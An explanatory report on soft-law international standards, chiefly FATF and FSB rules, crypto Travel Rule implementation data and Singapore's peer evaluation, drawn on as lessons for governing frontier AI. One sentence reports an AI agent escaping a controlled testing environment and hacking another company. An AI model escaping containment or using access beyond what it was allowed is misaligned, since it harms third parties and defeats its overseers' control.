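# Non-binding international standards for frontier AI and how they are implemented

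## What a non-binding international standard is

A non-binding international standard is a rule that governments or companies have agreed on but that creates no legal obligation by itself. Lawyers also call it soft law. The difference from a treaty is clearest where both cover the same subject, such as the financing of terrorism. Under the 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, a United Nations treaty, every state that has joined "shall" make such financing a crime, and a state that breaks the treaty is legally responsible. Ukraine sued Russia under this convention at the International Court of Justice in 2017, and in 2024 the Court ruled that Russia had breached it by failing to investigate people whom Ukraine suspected of the offence.

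The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering, deals with the same crime in its Recommendation 5. FATF goes further than the treaty by asking countries to punish the funding of a terrorist group even where nobody can tie the money to a particular attack. But the Recommendation only sets out what countries "should" do, and no international court can hear a complaint about it. FATF's *Mandate* (2019), which sets out what the organisation does, is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", though members commit in it to "fully implement" the Recommendations.

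Ministers set up the FATF in 1989 as a temporary forum. It is now a permanent standard-setter that writes and updates 40 Recommendations. In April 2022 it had 39 members, made up of two regional organisations and 37 jurisdictions (countries or territories with their own laws and regulators), which together produced about 85% of world output (FATF, 2022). Nine regional bodies modelled on it, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, bring the total to 205 jurisdictions. The regional bodies can help draft the standards, but only the members sit in the Plenary, the meeting that adopts them by consensus. Most of the 205 jurisdictions have therefore committed to anti-money-laundering rules on which they had no vote of their own, although the members are home to 59% of the world's people.

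### Binding, precise, checked

A non-binding standard can still be precise, and outsiders can still check whether it is followed. Political scientists grade international commitments by obligation (how far the text binds in law), precision (how exactly it specifies what to do) and delegation (how much authority outsiders have to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes), which can vary independently. For a rule that no court applies, delegation comes down largely to whether anybody checks compliance.

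The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer legally requires its parties to take "appropriate measures" but sets no limit for any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. The FATF's Recommendations, by contrast, have no legal force, but interpretive notes spell out the detail, and every member jurisdiction agrees to a mutual evaluation, a peer review that ends in a published report. The FATF's mandate also includes checking how well jurisdictions carry out the financial parts of United Nations Security Council resolutions on terrorism and weapons proliferation, which can be legally binding even though the FATF's own Recommendations are not.

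The Financial Stability Board (FSB) works in a similar way. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and the G20 group of large economies gave it its present form in 2009, during the financial crisis. In its charter, the Financial Stability Board (2012) disclaims legal rights and obligations in the same words as the FATF. Member jurisdictions still commit to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews. The FSB describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure".

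In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which has even less force than its usual publications. It offers 12 practices to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Four concern governance, such as board oversight and accountability. Six cover an AI system's life cycle, from the first risk assessment and the choice of a model to testing and human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers. The front matter repeats that the FSB's decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". The draft also calls the practices a "menu" and says it is not intended to establish an international standard. In the terms used so far, it is guidance, since it is non-binding, fairly general and has no review of its own.

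The practices cover all types of AI. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said in its announcement that it had not developed them for the recent risks of frontier models, though some of them would help. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so a rule for frontier models covers different systems from one year to the next. Less than three months after the draft, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, cautioned the G20 about frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the worry was cyber risk.

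The FSB's text makes some readers nervous despite its many disclaimers. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks but asked that nobody turn the practices or case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). The law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors behave (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Both have a stake in the matter, since the association speaks for firms that would bear the cost of new rules and the law firm sells advice on them. Their responses show that well-informed people expect non-binding texts to lead to firmer requirements, but not whether this one will.

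### Why governments choose soft law

A state's promise is worth more when the other side believes it, and legal force is one of the few ways to make it believable. Governments that choose a non-binding form therefore seem at first to be giving up credibility on purpose.

Part of the explanation is that treaties take time. After negotiators finish one, each state has to ratify it, often by a vote in parliament, and a substantial amendment usually has to go through the same process. The FSB published its draft AI practices on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October, and no parliament had to vote on them. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final text is stronger than the draft on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human oversight. It now calls for clear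 triggers that require an agent to seek human approval, and it drops a line that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) adds that the FSB will update the practices as necessary.

The institutions themselves are just as easy to change. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2015), a legal commentary on the FATF's earlier mandate, notes that the organisation has a flexible structure and no binding founding instrument. Its ministers used that flexibility in 2019, when they made the temporary forum permanent by approving a new mandate at a meeting in Washington.

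Ease of revision matters most when governments doubt that today's rule will still be right in a few years. Soft law lets them agree on a direction and leave a standing body to adjust the details. It also intrudes less on sovereignty, and a government that changes its mind can withdraw without breaching a legal duty, though it may face political consequences. This makes it easier for states with different interests to agree to the same text. Legal force adds very little when every country gains from doing the same thing as the others and cares less about which option they choose, so publishing one agreed version is enough.

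A subtler argument concerns punishment. When a court orders a company to pay damages, the victim receives what the offender loses. Sanctions between states seldom work like that. Trade retaliation, for example, usually hurts both sides, so a stronger instrument deters more breaches but also makes each remaining breach more expensive for everyone. Some invented numbers show how this can tip the choice. Suppose a breach costs the parties 10 units between them. Under soft law a breach has a probability of 0.3, and the quarrel afterwards costs 1 more. A treaty brings the probability down to 0.2, but retaliation costs 8. The expected loss is

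- soft law: 0.3 × (10 + 1) = 3.3
- treaty: 0.2 × (10 + 8) = 3.6

and the parties do better with the weaker instrument, although it fails more often. Now let the breach itself cost 20. The losses become 6.3 under soft law and 5.6 under the treaty, and the treaty wins. On this reasoning soft law suits rules whose breach does moderate damage, which is an awkward result for anyone who hopes to use it against the gravest risks from AI. The comparison does assume that a treaty is on offer. If the realistic alternative is no agreement at all, a soft rule only has to beat nothing.

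The drawback of this flexibility is that a government's partners have it too. They can leave just as easily, and if one of them ignores the standard, there is no court to appeal to. Parliaments often have no say in the text, so the next government may feel little attachment to it.

A deeper objection, which also applies to treaties, is that governments may sign mainly what they already intended to do. High compliance would then show only that the rule required little of them. Soft law is especially open to this objection because signing is so easy. The only good answer is evidence that behaviour changed after the rule arrived, in a direction governments would not have taken anyway. Such evidence is hard to get for most non-binding standards. The FATF is a valuable case in large part because its reviewers have been rating countries against a common method for years.

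### Rules for states and rules for companies

Those ratings assess technical compliance and effectiveness separately. Technical compliance means that the laws, powers and procedures set out in a standard exist, while effectiveness means that they produce the intended results. The two can differ widely, as they do for rules on identifying who really owns a company. These rules matter because anonymous shell companies are a common tool for laundering money. FATF found that 52% of the jurisdictions assessed by the end of 2021 had adequate laws and structures on this point, but only 9% were substantially effective. In April 2024, the ministers still spoke of "gaps in effective implementation", according to FATF's *Ministerial declarations*.

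The FATF addresses its Recommendations to states. A government that follows them writes them into national law or regulation, a step called transposition, and the national law then binds the banks. Officials from other countries can start much of their checking from public material. They can read the statutes, count the prosecutions and question the ministries. They also have some leverage over the government, because it will one day review their countries in turn and because the FATF publishes a "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

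A standard can also address companies directly rather than states. The FSB's AI practices are written for boards and senior managers, and the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 governments agreed in 2023, is written for organisations that develop advanced AI. Peer review works poorly for companies because their peers are competitors, and they have good commercial reasons not to open their files to them. The relevant facts, such as which tests a developer ran on a model before release and what the results were, are held inside the firm and can't be found by reading national statutes. An outside auditor, a regulator, or an institute with the right to test the model needs access. But companies are bound by national law in a way that states are not bound by international law, so a regulator that likes a voluntary code can make it compulsory in its own country.

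In practice the two kinds overlap, because a standard for states usually aims to change what companies do. The FATF's own results are poor in this respect. Among 120 assessed countries, 97% had low to moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. Governments could likewise adopt an AI standard that developers then ignored, and a review that looked only at legislation would miss this.

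Compute and AI incidents are two concrete examples of the problem of cross-border rules for AI. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A developer in one country can rent it from a provider in another, so no single government sees all of it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, though legal definitions differ on what counts. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which CNA lists among the reasons for policymakers' growing concern. Other developers and governments have an interest in learning about such incidents quickly and in a form they can compare with earlier ones.

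Most international rules on frontier AI have no legal force, and a treaty with strong enforcement is unlikely soon. So it is important to know what makes rules without legal force change behaviour, and whether those conditions exist for AI.

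## How a non-binding standard becomes national law

Crypto-assets, another fast-moving technology, are the closest parallel to frontier AI in which the uptake of soft law has been measured. They are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people can send to each other without a bank. Money launderers can use firms that exchange, transfer or store these tokens for customers, much as they can use a careless bank, and in 2018 the FATF extended Recommendation 15, its rule on new technologies, to these firms. Its annual progress reports, published since 2020, include figures on how much of the standard countries have written into law and how much of that law they enforce.

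### From the Recommendation to the inspector

The FATF amended Recommendation 15 in October 2018 and added definitions of a virtual asset (its term for a crypto-asset) and of the firms that deal in them. The text of an interpretive note setting out the details was ready by February 2019, according to FATF's *Public Statement* (2019), and the FATF adopted it on 21 June.

Under the note, countries should assess the risks from crypto-assets, license or register the firms, supervise them and punish those that break the rules. The FATF's *Public Statement on Virtual Assets and Related Providers* (2019) adds that a country may not leave supervision to an industry body. Firms must identify their customers, keep records, report suspicious transactions and screen for people under sanctions. The statement calls these requirements "binding", although the FATF's mandate disclaims legal obligations. In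 practice, "binding" means that the FATF expects countries to comply and will rate them on whether they do.

The FATF published guidance on the same day and updated it in 2021. The update explained, among other things, how the standard applies to stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the same value as a currency such as the dollar. Guidance adds no duties, so the FATF can use it to deal with new products without amending the standard.

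Each country then implements the standard itself. The government carries out a national risk assessment and decides whether to allow the sector or ban it. If it allows the sector, parliament passes a statute or a ministry issues regulations, and a regulator then licenses firms, inspects them and penalises offenders. A country that stops at any of these points can still truthfully say it has begun implementing the standard.

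### The Travel Rule

The most demanding part of the standard is the Travel Rule, which takes a duty banks already had for wire transfers under Recommendation 16 and extends it to crypto-assets. When a customer of an exchange in Paris sends bitcoin to a customer of an exchange in Tokyo, the blockchain, bitcoin's public ledger, records two addresses but no names. The Travel Rule requires the Paris exchange to collect identifying information about the sender and the recipient, pass it securely to the Tokyo exchange at the time of the transfer, and keep a copy. The Tokyo exchange also keeps a copy, and investigators in either country can ask for it.

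The rule works properly only if both the sending and receiving exchanges follow it. If the receiving exchange is in a country without the rule, it may have no duty to take the information or to hand it over later. The FATF calls this the "sunrise issue", since the rule comes into force at different times in different places. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes a large fraud case in which Nigerian investigators traced money to several global exchanges but could get no further, because the transfers carried no data on the sender and recipient and the foreign firms and authorities did not answer requests.

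The Travel Rule may need legal force even though governments gain from matching rules, because the last countries to adopt it may benefit from waiting. An exchange in a country without the rule has lower costs and can attract customers who would rather not give their names.

### Routes into the statute book

The European Union provides the clearest example of the FATF's text becoming binding law. The EU already had a regulation that applied the FATF's wire-transfer rules to banks, and it rewrote that regulation to cover crypto-assets. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) cites Recommendations 15 and 16 and lists their uniform application across the Union as an aim. The regulation's definition of crypto-assets comes from another EU law of the same year and corresponds to the FATF's.

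The EU even followed the FATF on small payments. For ordinary money transfers, firms generally have to verify the accuracy of the information only above €1,000. For crypto-assets, the same requirements apply whatever the amount, and the preamble gives several reasons. Criminals can automatically split a large sum into many small transfers, use each address only once, and move the pieces across borders very quickly. Prices are also so volatile that it is hard to tell whether linked transfers exceed a threshold in total. The preamble also cites the FATF's requirement to treat every crypto transfer as cross-border.

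An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so no national parliament had to write this one into its own law. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a regulation on information accompanying transfers of funds* records that Parliament approved the text by 529 votes to 29 in April 2023 and that the regulation applied from 30 December 2024. The FATF took eight months to go from the amendment to the interpretive note, and the Travel Rule took another five and a half years to apply across the EU. Soft law may be quick to write, but it loses much of its advantage over a treaty once a country has to legislate.

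The United Nations Security Council gives the FATF political weight. In 2005 it strongly urged all states to implement the FATF's Recommendations, and in Resolution 2462 of March 2019 it welcomed the work on crypto-assets. These statements create no legal duty, but they help a finance ministry argue at home that the rules come from more than a group of rich countries. The G20 finance ministers also gave their support in 2019.

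The need for loans gives governments a more direct reason to act. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the FATF's standards to assess how well a country guards against money laundering, and the IMF sometimes makes loans conditional on anti-money-laundering reforms. El Salvador, which had made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, agreed under a $1.4 billion IMF programme to make accepting it voluntary for businesses and to tighten the regulation of digital assets. The IMF's concerns there went beyond money laundering, so the case shows the influence of a lender more than that of Recommendation 15.

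Trading partners can also make non-compliance harder for a country's firms. The FATF says a country may treat all crypto firms from a place without effective licensing as higher-risk, which means extra checks and delays for those firms' customers. Before a licensed exchange opens an account for a foreign one, it is supposed to check how well the foreign exchange's home country supervises it. Firms in a badly regulated country that need banks and exchanges elsewhere therefore have some reason to want better regulation.

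These pressures usually occur together, so it is hard to say which of them led a particular parliament to act. The EU is the exception because its law cites the source. All 20 EU states in the FATF's latest country table report having the Travel Rule.

### Ratings since 2022

The seventh progress report, FATF (2026), published in July, gives the ratings of every jurisdiction that assessors had checked against the crypto rules by April 2026. The ratings measure technical compliance, not effectiveness.

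| Year | Assessed | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant | At least largely compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 0 | 12 | 33 | 8 | 23% |
| 2023 | 98 | 1 | 24 | 50 | 23 | 26% |
| 2024 | 130 | 1 | 32 | 65 | 32 | 25% |
| 2025 | 138 | 1 | 40 | 68 | 29 | 30% |
| 2026 | 149 | 1 | 51 | 64 | 33 | 35% |

(The FATF's chart prints no total for 2022. The percentages imply 53 jurisdictions, none of them fully compliant.)

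Seven years after the interpretive note, about a third of assessed jurisdictions had most of the required laws. The trend is upward but slow, and part of it comes from changes in which jurisdictions were assessed. Assessors added 11 between 2025 and 2026. These additions don't explain the whole change. The number of partially compliant jurisdictions fell by four, so at least four that were already in the group received a different rating.

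The only fully compliant jurisdiction is the Bahamas, which got its rating in 2022. In November of that year FTX, a large crypto exchange based there, collapsed after misusing billions of dollars of its customers' money. The rating covers laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud by an exchange against its customers, so it is consistent with FTX's collapse and doesn't mean that a jurisdiction's exchanges are well run.

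Jurisdictions with large crypto markets comply more often than the average. The FATF's country table covers its members plus 31 other jurisdictions with a lot of crypto trading or many users, which together make up about 97% of the world market. Of the 63 that have a rating, 34 (54%) are at least largely compliant. That is more encouraging than 35%, but criminals need only a few badly regulated places. Assessors rated Cambodia non-compliant in 2021. Between August 2021 and January 2025, one financial conglomerate there laundered at least $4 billion, some of it from North Korean cyber thefts.

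### From law to enforcement

In addition to the ratings, the FATF asks governments what they have done. The next table shows their answers next to the assessors' findings where the two cover similar topics.

| Step | Governments that report it, 2026 | Assessed jurisdictions that meet or mostly meet the matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 124 of 145 (86%) | 48 of 149 (32%) |
| Firms need a licence or registration | 95 of 130 (73%) | 59 of 149 (40%) |
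| At least one firm licensed or registered | 76 of 130 (58%) | no matching criterion |
| Inspection of firms | 77 of 95 (81%) | 62 of 149 (42%) |
| Enforcement or other action against firms | 67 of 95 (71%) | no direct match |
| Travel Rule in law | 91 of 109 (83%) | 43 of 149 (29%) |
| Any supervisory or enforcement action on the Travel Rule | 36 of 91 (40%) | no matching criterion |

The drop is steepest for the Travel Rule. Most governments that answered have passed the law, but 55 of the 91 with a law had not issued a finding or directive, or taken any other action, over a firm's compliance with it. The FATF suggests that many of these laws are new and that regulators are still setting up supervision, which is plausible because only 35 respondents had such a law in 2023. Some governments may instead have passed the law mainly to have it on the books, and the survey results fit either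 explanation.

The difference between the columns is harder to interpret. Almost three quarters of respondents say they require licences, while assessors were satisfied with the licensing rules of only 40% of the jurisdictions they examined. The figures differ partly because the assessors' criteria cover more than the survey questions. For example, the criterion on risk requires a country to act on its risk assessment as well as write one, and the criterion that contains the Travel Rule also covers other precautions, such as customer checks. They also differ partly because a rating can predate a country's latest changes. The United Arab Emirates now reports having taken every step in the country table, but its rating of partially compliant dates from 2021.

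Governments may also be overstating their compliance. Nobody checks the survey answers independently, and some countries reported inspecting crypto firms although they had never licensed one. FATF (2025) said that "inflated responses" might explain part of the difference, while the 2026 report refers more mildly to reporting inconsistencies. Because the ratings are old and the survey answers are unchecked, the true level of compliance probably lies between the two sets of figures.

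A country can have the law and still fall short of the standard. Belgium is bound by the EU regulation and reports having licensing, inspections and the Travel Rule in place, but assessors rated it non-compliant in 2025. It also reports no enforcement action against crypto firms.

The standard has made the least progress on decentralised finance (DeFi), trading and lending services that run largely as software on a blockchain. The FATF's rules apply if somebody controls the service, even if that person is hard to find, but they don't cover a truly decentralised service. In the 2026 survey, 44 of 142 governments said that their measures covered DeFi. Only four required a licence, two had issued one and one had taken enforcement action. The year before, 47 governments had said that they required licences for certain DeFi services. The fall is much more likely to reflect a different question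 or more careful answers than 43 governments repealing their rules within a year.

### Reading the survey with care

The percentages in these reports depend heavily on which jurisdictions answered. In 2026 the FATF received replies from 147 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network, down from 163, and it assumes that the 58 that did not reply have made no progress. It also skips questions that do not apply, such as asking a country that bans crypto-assets about its Travel Rule, so the denominators in the table range from 91 to 145. Measured against the whole network, the share of jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law is 44% (91 of 205) rather than 83%. Excluding the 21 that reported a complete ban raises it to about half.

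Comparisons between years suffer as well:

- The share of governments with a risk assessment rose from 76% to 86%, but the number was 124 in both years. Fewer governments answered.
- The share that require licences fell from 82% (96 of 117) to 73% (95 of 130), although the number hardly changed.
- The share with a Travel Rule law rose from 73% (85 of 117) to 83% (91 of 109). With the old denominator the new figure would be 78%, so about half of the improvement comes from counting fewer countries.

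The 2026 report's summary does not always match its body. The summary says that "almost half" of the jurisdictions with Travel Rule laws have taken no action on them, but the body gives 55 of 91, or 60%. It also says that more jurisdictions reported a risk assessment, when the number had stayed the same. Finally, it says that countries with bans "have not progressed" in acting against illegal firms, but according to the body, 16 of the 21 countries with complete bans reported such action, up from 9 of 17 in 2025. That sentence in the summary is almost word for word the same as one in the 2025 report, where it was correct, so it looks like a leftover. In all three cases, the body's figures are safer to use.

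### Banning the sector instead

A government that doesn't want to regulate crypto firms can prohibit them and still comply with Recommendation 15. The number of respondents reporting a complete or partial ban rose from 16 of 151 in 2023 to 33 of 144 in 2026. Twelve of the 33 have partial bans, which often forbid payment in crypto-assets but allow some investment or trading under supervision.

A ban spares the government a licensing system and the Travel Rule, but the country still has to assess the risks, find the firms that operate illegally and punish them. Customers can reach foreign platforms through an app, and some platforms advise them to hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). A ban also means that the authorities get no reports from licensed exchanges. In India, where the sector is legal, a licensed exchange reported suspicious transactions that led the authorities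 to an unregistered Caribbean platform, and India then blocked access to it.

The country table contains indirect evidence that bans often leave a large market in place. Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia and Morocco all report complete bans. None is a FATF member, so they can only be in the table because they have substantial crypto trading or many users.

Six of the 22 rated countries with full or partial bans (27%) are largely compliant, compared with 35% of all assessed jurisdictions. The group is small, so the difference could easily be due to chance. China and Egypt have complete bans and are rated largely compliant, so a ban can satisfy assessors, though it may not keep criminals out.

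### Firms that operate from elsewhere

Even a country with good laws and active inspectors struggles to regulate offshore firms, which serve its residents from another jurisdiction. (Compute rented from a foreign provider raises a similar problem.) The difficulty starts with the standard, whose interpretive note requires a country to license companies created on its territory but says only that it "may" license foreign firms that serve its residents. In the 2026 survey, 43 of 114 governments said they licensed such foreign firms in at least some circumstances.

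The optional wording let firms choose their regulator. OKX, one of the world's largest exchanges, was based in the Seychelles. It officially blocked American customers while actively seeking them, and its staff told some of them how to get around the block by giving false information. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Few countries could have forced it to do so, because few have a market that a global exchange can't do without or prosecutors with such international reach.

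Tighter domestic rules can push customers towards offshore firms. In 2022, India introduced a tax on crypto income and a 1% levy that the exchange usually has to deduct from each transfer. Regulated Indian firms later reported that a significant share of trading had moved to unregistered foreign platforms. These firms have an interest in saying so, but the taxes did give traders a reason to move.

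Some offshore firms also get into regulated markets through accounts at other exchanges. In Estonia an unlicensed firm opened an account at a licensed exchange by posing as a private individual. The volume and timing of its trades revealed what it was doing, as did email addresses that contained the name of a trading platform. Such arrangements are called nested exchanges, and they can be legitimate if the host knows whom it is serving. Binance, the world's largest exchange, lacked adequate controls, and Suex and Garantex, two exchanges that the United States later sanctioned, operated inside it.

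Licensing foreign firms brings them within the law, but their records usually stay abroad. When the French and Spanish authorities asked local exchanges about certain customers, the exchanges replied that another branch of their group served those customers. In the Spanish cases, the "branch" was an outside data-processing company with no licence and no duty to answer. German police who traced about €800,000 linked to drug sales were sent from one country to another for information. After a German court ordered the seizure, obtaining the assets took roughly four months. Other requests have taken up to a year, according to the FATF, while a crypto transfer can cross several borders in minutes.

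## How countries assess one another

The ratings for crypto-assets are a small part of a country's mutual evaluation. Officials from several other countries spend more than a year examining its laws against money laundering and terrorist financing and how it applies them. Every FATF member has to lend staff to evaluate other members.

### From questionnaire to plenary

The assessed country carries the burden of proof. Under the October 2024 version of its procedures, which applied when Singapore's evaluation began, FATF (2024) expects a country to show both that it complies and that its system works. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the country itself. Seven months before the visit, the government submits a questionnaire on any laws it has changed and an account of the risks it faces. Three months later, it submits statistics, case studies and other evidence of results. The FATF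 also invites other governments to describe how well the country cooperates with their investigators, and the country may respond. Assessors can use outside sources too, and FATF (2022) tells them in its methodology not to accept a country's view of its own risks uncritically.

An FATF assessment team usually has five or six experts, who together must cover law, finance and law enforcement, so a round covering 37 member jurisdictions takes roughly 200 assessors. Most assessors come from other FATF members. Those named in FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) worked for public bodies in Australia, China, India, Indonesia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A member that hasn't supplied its share of staff by June 2031 will have to pay a charge instead.

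Before the visit, the assessors read the country's laws and draft preliminary ratings for them, so they spend most of the visit examining whether the laws work. The visit lasts 13 to 16 working days, with nine or ten days of meetings. The assessors question ministries, police, supervisors and private firms, and can ask to meet the firms without an official present. The host government must ensure that nobody bugs the meetings. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards the ratings, which gives governments a good reason to pass bills quickly before then.

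At least 29 weeks then pass before the FATF's Plenary discusses the report, and the country spends much of that time arguing with the assessors. It has four weeks to comment on the first draft, can comment again on the second, and then meets them in person. Three outside reviewers, who for Singapore came from the World Bank, Finland and Israel, check the second draft for mistakes and for consistency with earlier reports. The reviewers can't change the report, but the assessors have to answer their substantive comments. All members receive the revised draft six weeks before the Plenary and can propose issues for debate, which the chairs of a working group cut to about five.

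The Plenary discussion takes three to four hours. Members can change the text only by consensus, so the assessors' version stands if they disagree. This makes it hard for a country to win a better rating through last-minute lobbying, and about as hard to correct an error. After adoption, FATF can hold a report back if at least two parties raise the same serious concern about its quality. Otherwise it publishes the whole report, including the ratings.

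### Two scales

Assessors rate technical compliance for each of the 40 Recommendations and effectiveness for each of 11 Immediate Outcomes, which are results that a working system should produce. Immediate Outcome 7, for example, concerns whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering and whether courts punish it adequately. Each scale has four levels, shown here with Singapore's results.

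| Technical compliance | Singapore (of 40) | Effectiveness | Singapore (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | 24 | High: minor improvements needed | 0 |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | 14 | Substantial: moderate improvements needed | 7 |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | 2 | Moderate: major improvements needed | 4 |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | 0 | Low: fundamental improvements needed | 0 |

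The labels for effectiveness are kinder than their definitions. A country with a "moderate" rating needs major improvements.

The FATF added the effectiveness scale in 2013. In the previous round, assessors gave each Recommendation a single rating that combined the quality of the law with evidence of its use, so a poor rating could mean either that the law was bad or that a good law was not being applied.

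Both scales rely on assessors' judgment. Assessors mark each legal requirement as met, mostly met, partly met or not met, then decide how much each gap matters in that country. They have even more discretion over effectiveness, because they weigh what the authorities achieved against the country's main risks. A tax haven and a country with an active terrorist group can have the same statistics but deserve different ratings.

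### What the fifth round changed

Earlier rounds of evaluations lasted ten years on average, according to FATF. The fifth round, which began in 2024, should take six years. To save time, assessors re-examine technical compliance only where the country has changed its laws or FATF has changed the standard. FATF starts with the countries assessed longest ago, and also considers risk and the size of the financial sector (FATF, 2022). It expects regional bodies to follow, using the same methodology, as they finish their previous rounds.

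Each report now comes with a roadmap of key recommended actions, normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome. The FATF's president sends the roadmap to the responsible minister, and the country has three years to complete the actions. Singapore's roadmap contains 12 actions, three for each of the four outcomes on which the country got a moderate rating.

A country's original ratings determine how closely its progress is checked after three years. If assessors found it non-compliant with any Recommendation, or rated it moderate on six or more outcomes, it goes into enhanced follow-up, and experts from other countries analyse what it has done. A few other results also trigger enhanced follow-up. Countries with the worst ratings are referred to a separate group that can propose them for public listing. A member in enhanced follow-up that fails to finish its roadmap can expect a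 visit to its ministers, then a public statement and, as a last resort, a debate about suspending its membership.

Singapore's results put it in regular follow-up, which is much gentler. Two more ratings of "moderate" would have brought in outside experts. Instead, Singapore will report on its own progress. Under FATF procedures, nobody analyses the parts of the report about effectiveness unless the country itself admits that an action is unfinished, and the FATF doesn't publish those parts. This gives a government an incentive to describe a half-finished action as "largely addressed", and its peers may not find out until the next full evaluation.

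### From 11,189 investigations to a "moderate"

Singapore's ratings show that a country can have good laws without equally good results. The assessors found it compliant with Recommendation 3, on making money laundering a crime, and with both Recommendations on the powers of investigators, but rated its results under Immediate Outcome 7 moderate.

Over five years, the authorities opened 11,189 money laundering investigations and referred 7,594 of them to prosecutors. Prosecutors brought cases against only 682 people, about 9 for every 100 referrals, and 82% of those cases ended in conviction.

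FATF criticized Singapore for the kinds of cases it pursued. More than 80% of the investigations began with a complaint from a victim of online fraud, and the typical defendant was a money mule, someone who lets criminals move money through their bank account. But Singapore's main laundering risk comes from crimes committed abroad, whose proceeds pass through its banks and companies. FATF found far fewer investigations into corruption, tax crime and laundering through trade, and considered the sentences too low to deter anyone. The assessors credited Singapore with one very large success, a 2023 case in which foreigners had brought in about 3 billion Singapore dollars from illegal online gambling. The roadmap calls for more such cases and for prosecutions of the local directors and professionals who help launderers.

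Singapore opened 126 terrorist financing investigations and prosecuted six cases, or about 5%. All six ended in conviction, and the assessors rated this outcome "substantial". They thought that the sentences were appropriate and that the cases largely fitted the country's risks. But they also found no action against terrorist money passing through Singapore's banks, although the government had identified this as one of its highest risks. The rating is defensible, but another team could have given that omission more weight and rated the outcome "moderate" on the same facts.

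### Do the ratings measure anything?

The best-known criticism of the evaluations is that they mostly checked whether a country had done what the FATF recommended, rather than how much money laundering, or the crime behind it, the country had prevented and at what cost. Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter (2014) made this criticism in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, which studied how assessors had worked up to then and concluded that the exercise was not an evaluation in the social scientist's sense. If the Recommendations don't reduce crime, a country could follow all of them without preventing any.

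The FATF's effectiveness scale, adopted the year before their study appeared, meets part of the objection. Under the old system, Singapore's excellent statutes might have hidden its record on prosecuting money laundering. But under the new one, assessors still mostly count activity by the authorities, such as investigations, convictions and seizures. Ronald Pol (2018) made this point in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, arguing that many of the FATF's "outcomes" are really outputs. The Singapore report groups its 11 outcomes under three broader aims, one of which is to disrupt threats, but it gives ratings only for the 11 outcomes.

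Asset recovery shows which data are missing. Between 2020 and 2024, Singapore confiscated 3.9 billion Singapore dollars (2.9 billion US dollars), and the assessors rated this outcome substantial. To know whether crime became less profitable, they would also need to know how much dirty money entered the country and how much stayed away because of the risk of confiscation. Nobody has reliable figures for either. Halliday and colleagues returned to the subject in 2018, when reports using the new scale had begun to appear, and still found too little data to judge whether the system worked. It is somewhat unfair to blame the assessors for this, since criminals hide their income, but the ratings can't be more reliable than the data behind them.

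Even a rating of activity is useful only if different teams would give the same rating. There seems to be no published study in which two teams independently rated the same country, so nobody knows how much of the difference between two countries' ratings comes from their assessors. The FATF tries to keep teams consistent through training, a common methodology and outside reviewers. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure the remaining error.

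Ratings are also hard to compare over time because the standard changes. After Singapore's 2016 evaluation, the FATF raised the country's rating on the ownership of trusts from partially compliant to compliant, and its rating on the ownership of companies to largely compliant. In 2026 both were back at partially compliant. The FATF had tightened the two Recommendations in between, so the lower ratings may reflect stricter requirements rather than weaker rules in Singapore.

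Lobbying is harder still to study. The assessed country has several chances to argue for a better rating, mostly in private, and FATF keeps drafts and comments confidential, so researchers can't compare the ratings in the first draft with those in the published report. Evidence from another peer review gives some reason to suspect favouritism. *The relational politics of shame* (Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, 2018) found that governments criticised their strategic partners less severely in the United Nations' peer review of human rights. However, diplomats in that review speak openly for their governments, while FATF assessors have to declare conflicts of interest, work in a team of several nationalities and give reasons for each rating. These requirements should make favours harder to grant, but nobody has measured how much harder.

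### Bank rules and pandemics

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes non-binding capital standards for banks, has run a narrower kind of peer review since 2012. Its teams compare a jurisdiction's regulations with the Basel text and use data from the jurisdiction's banks to estimate how much each deviation changes the banks' capital ratios. The size of that effect helps determine the grade. This gives reviewers a common unit for deciding whether a gap matters, which FATF assessors don't have.

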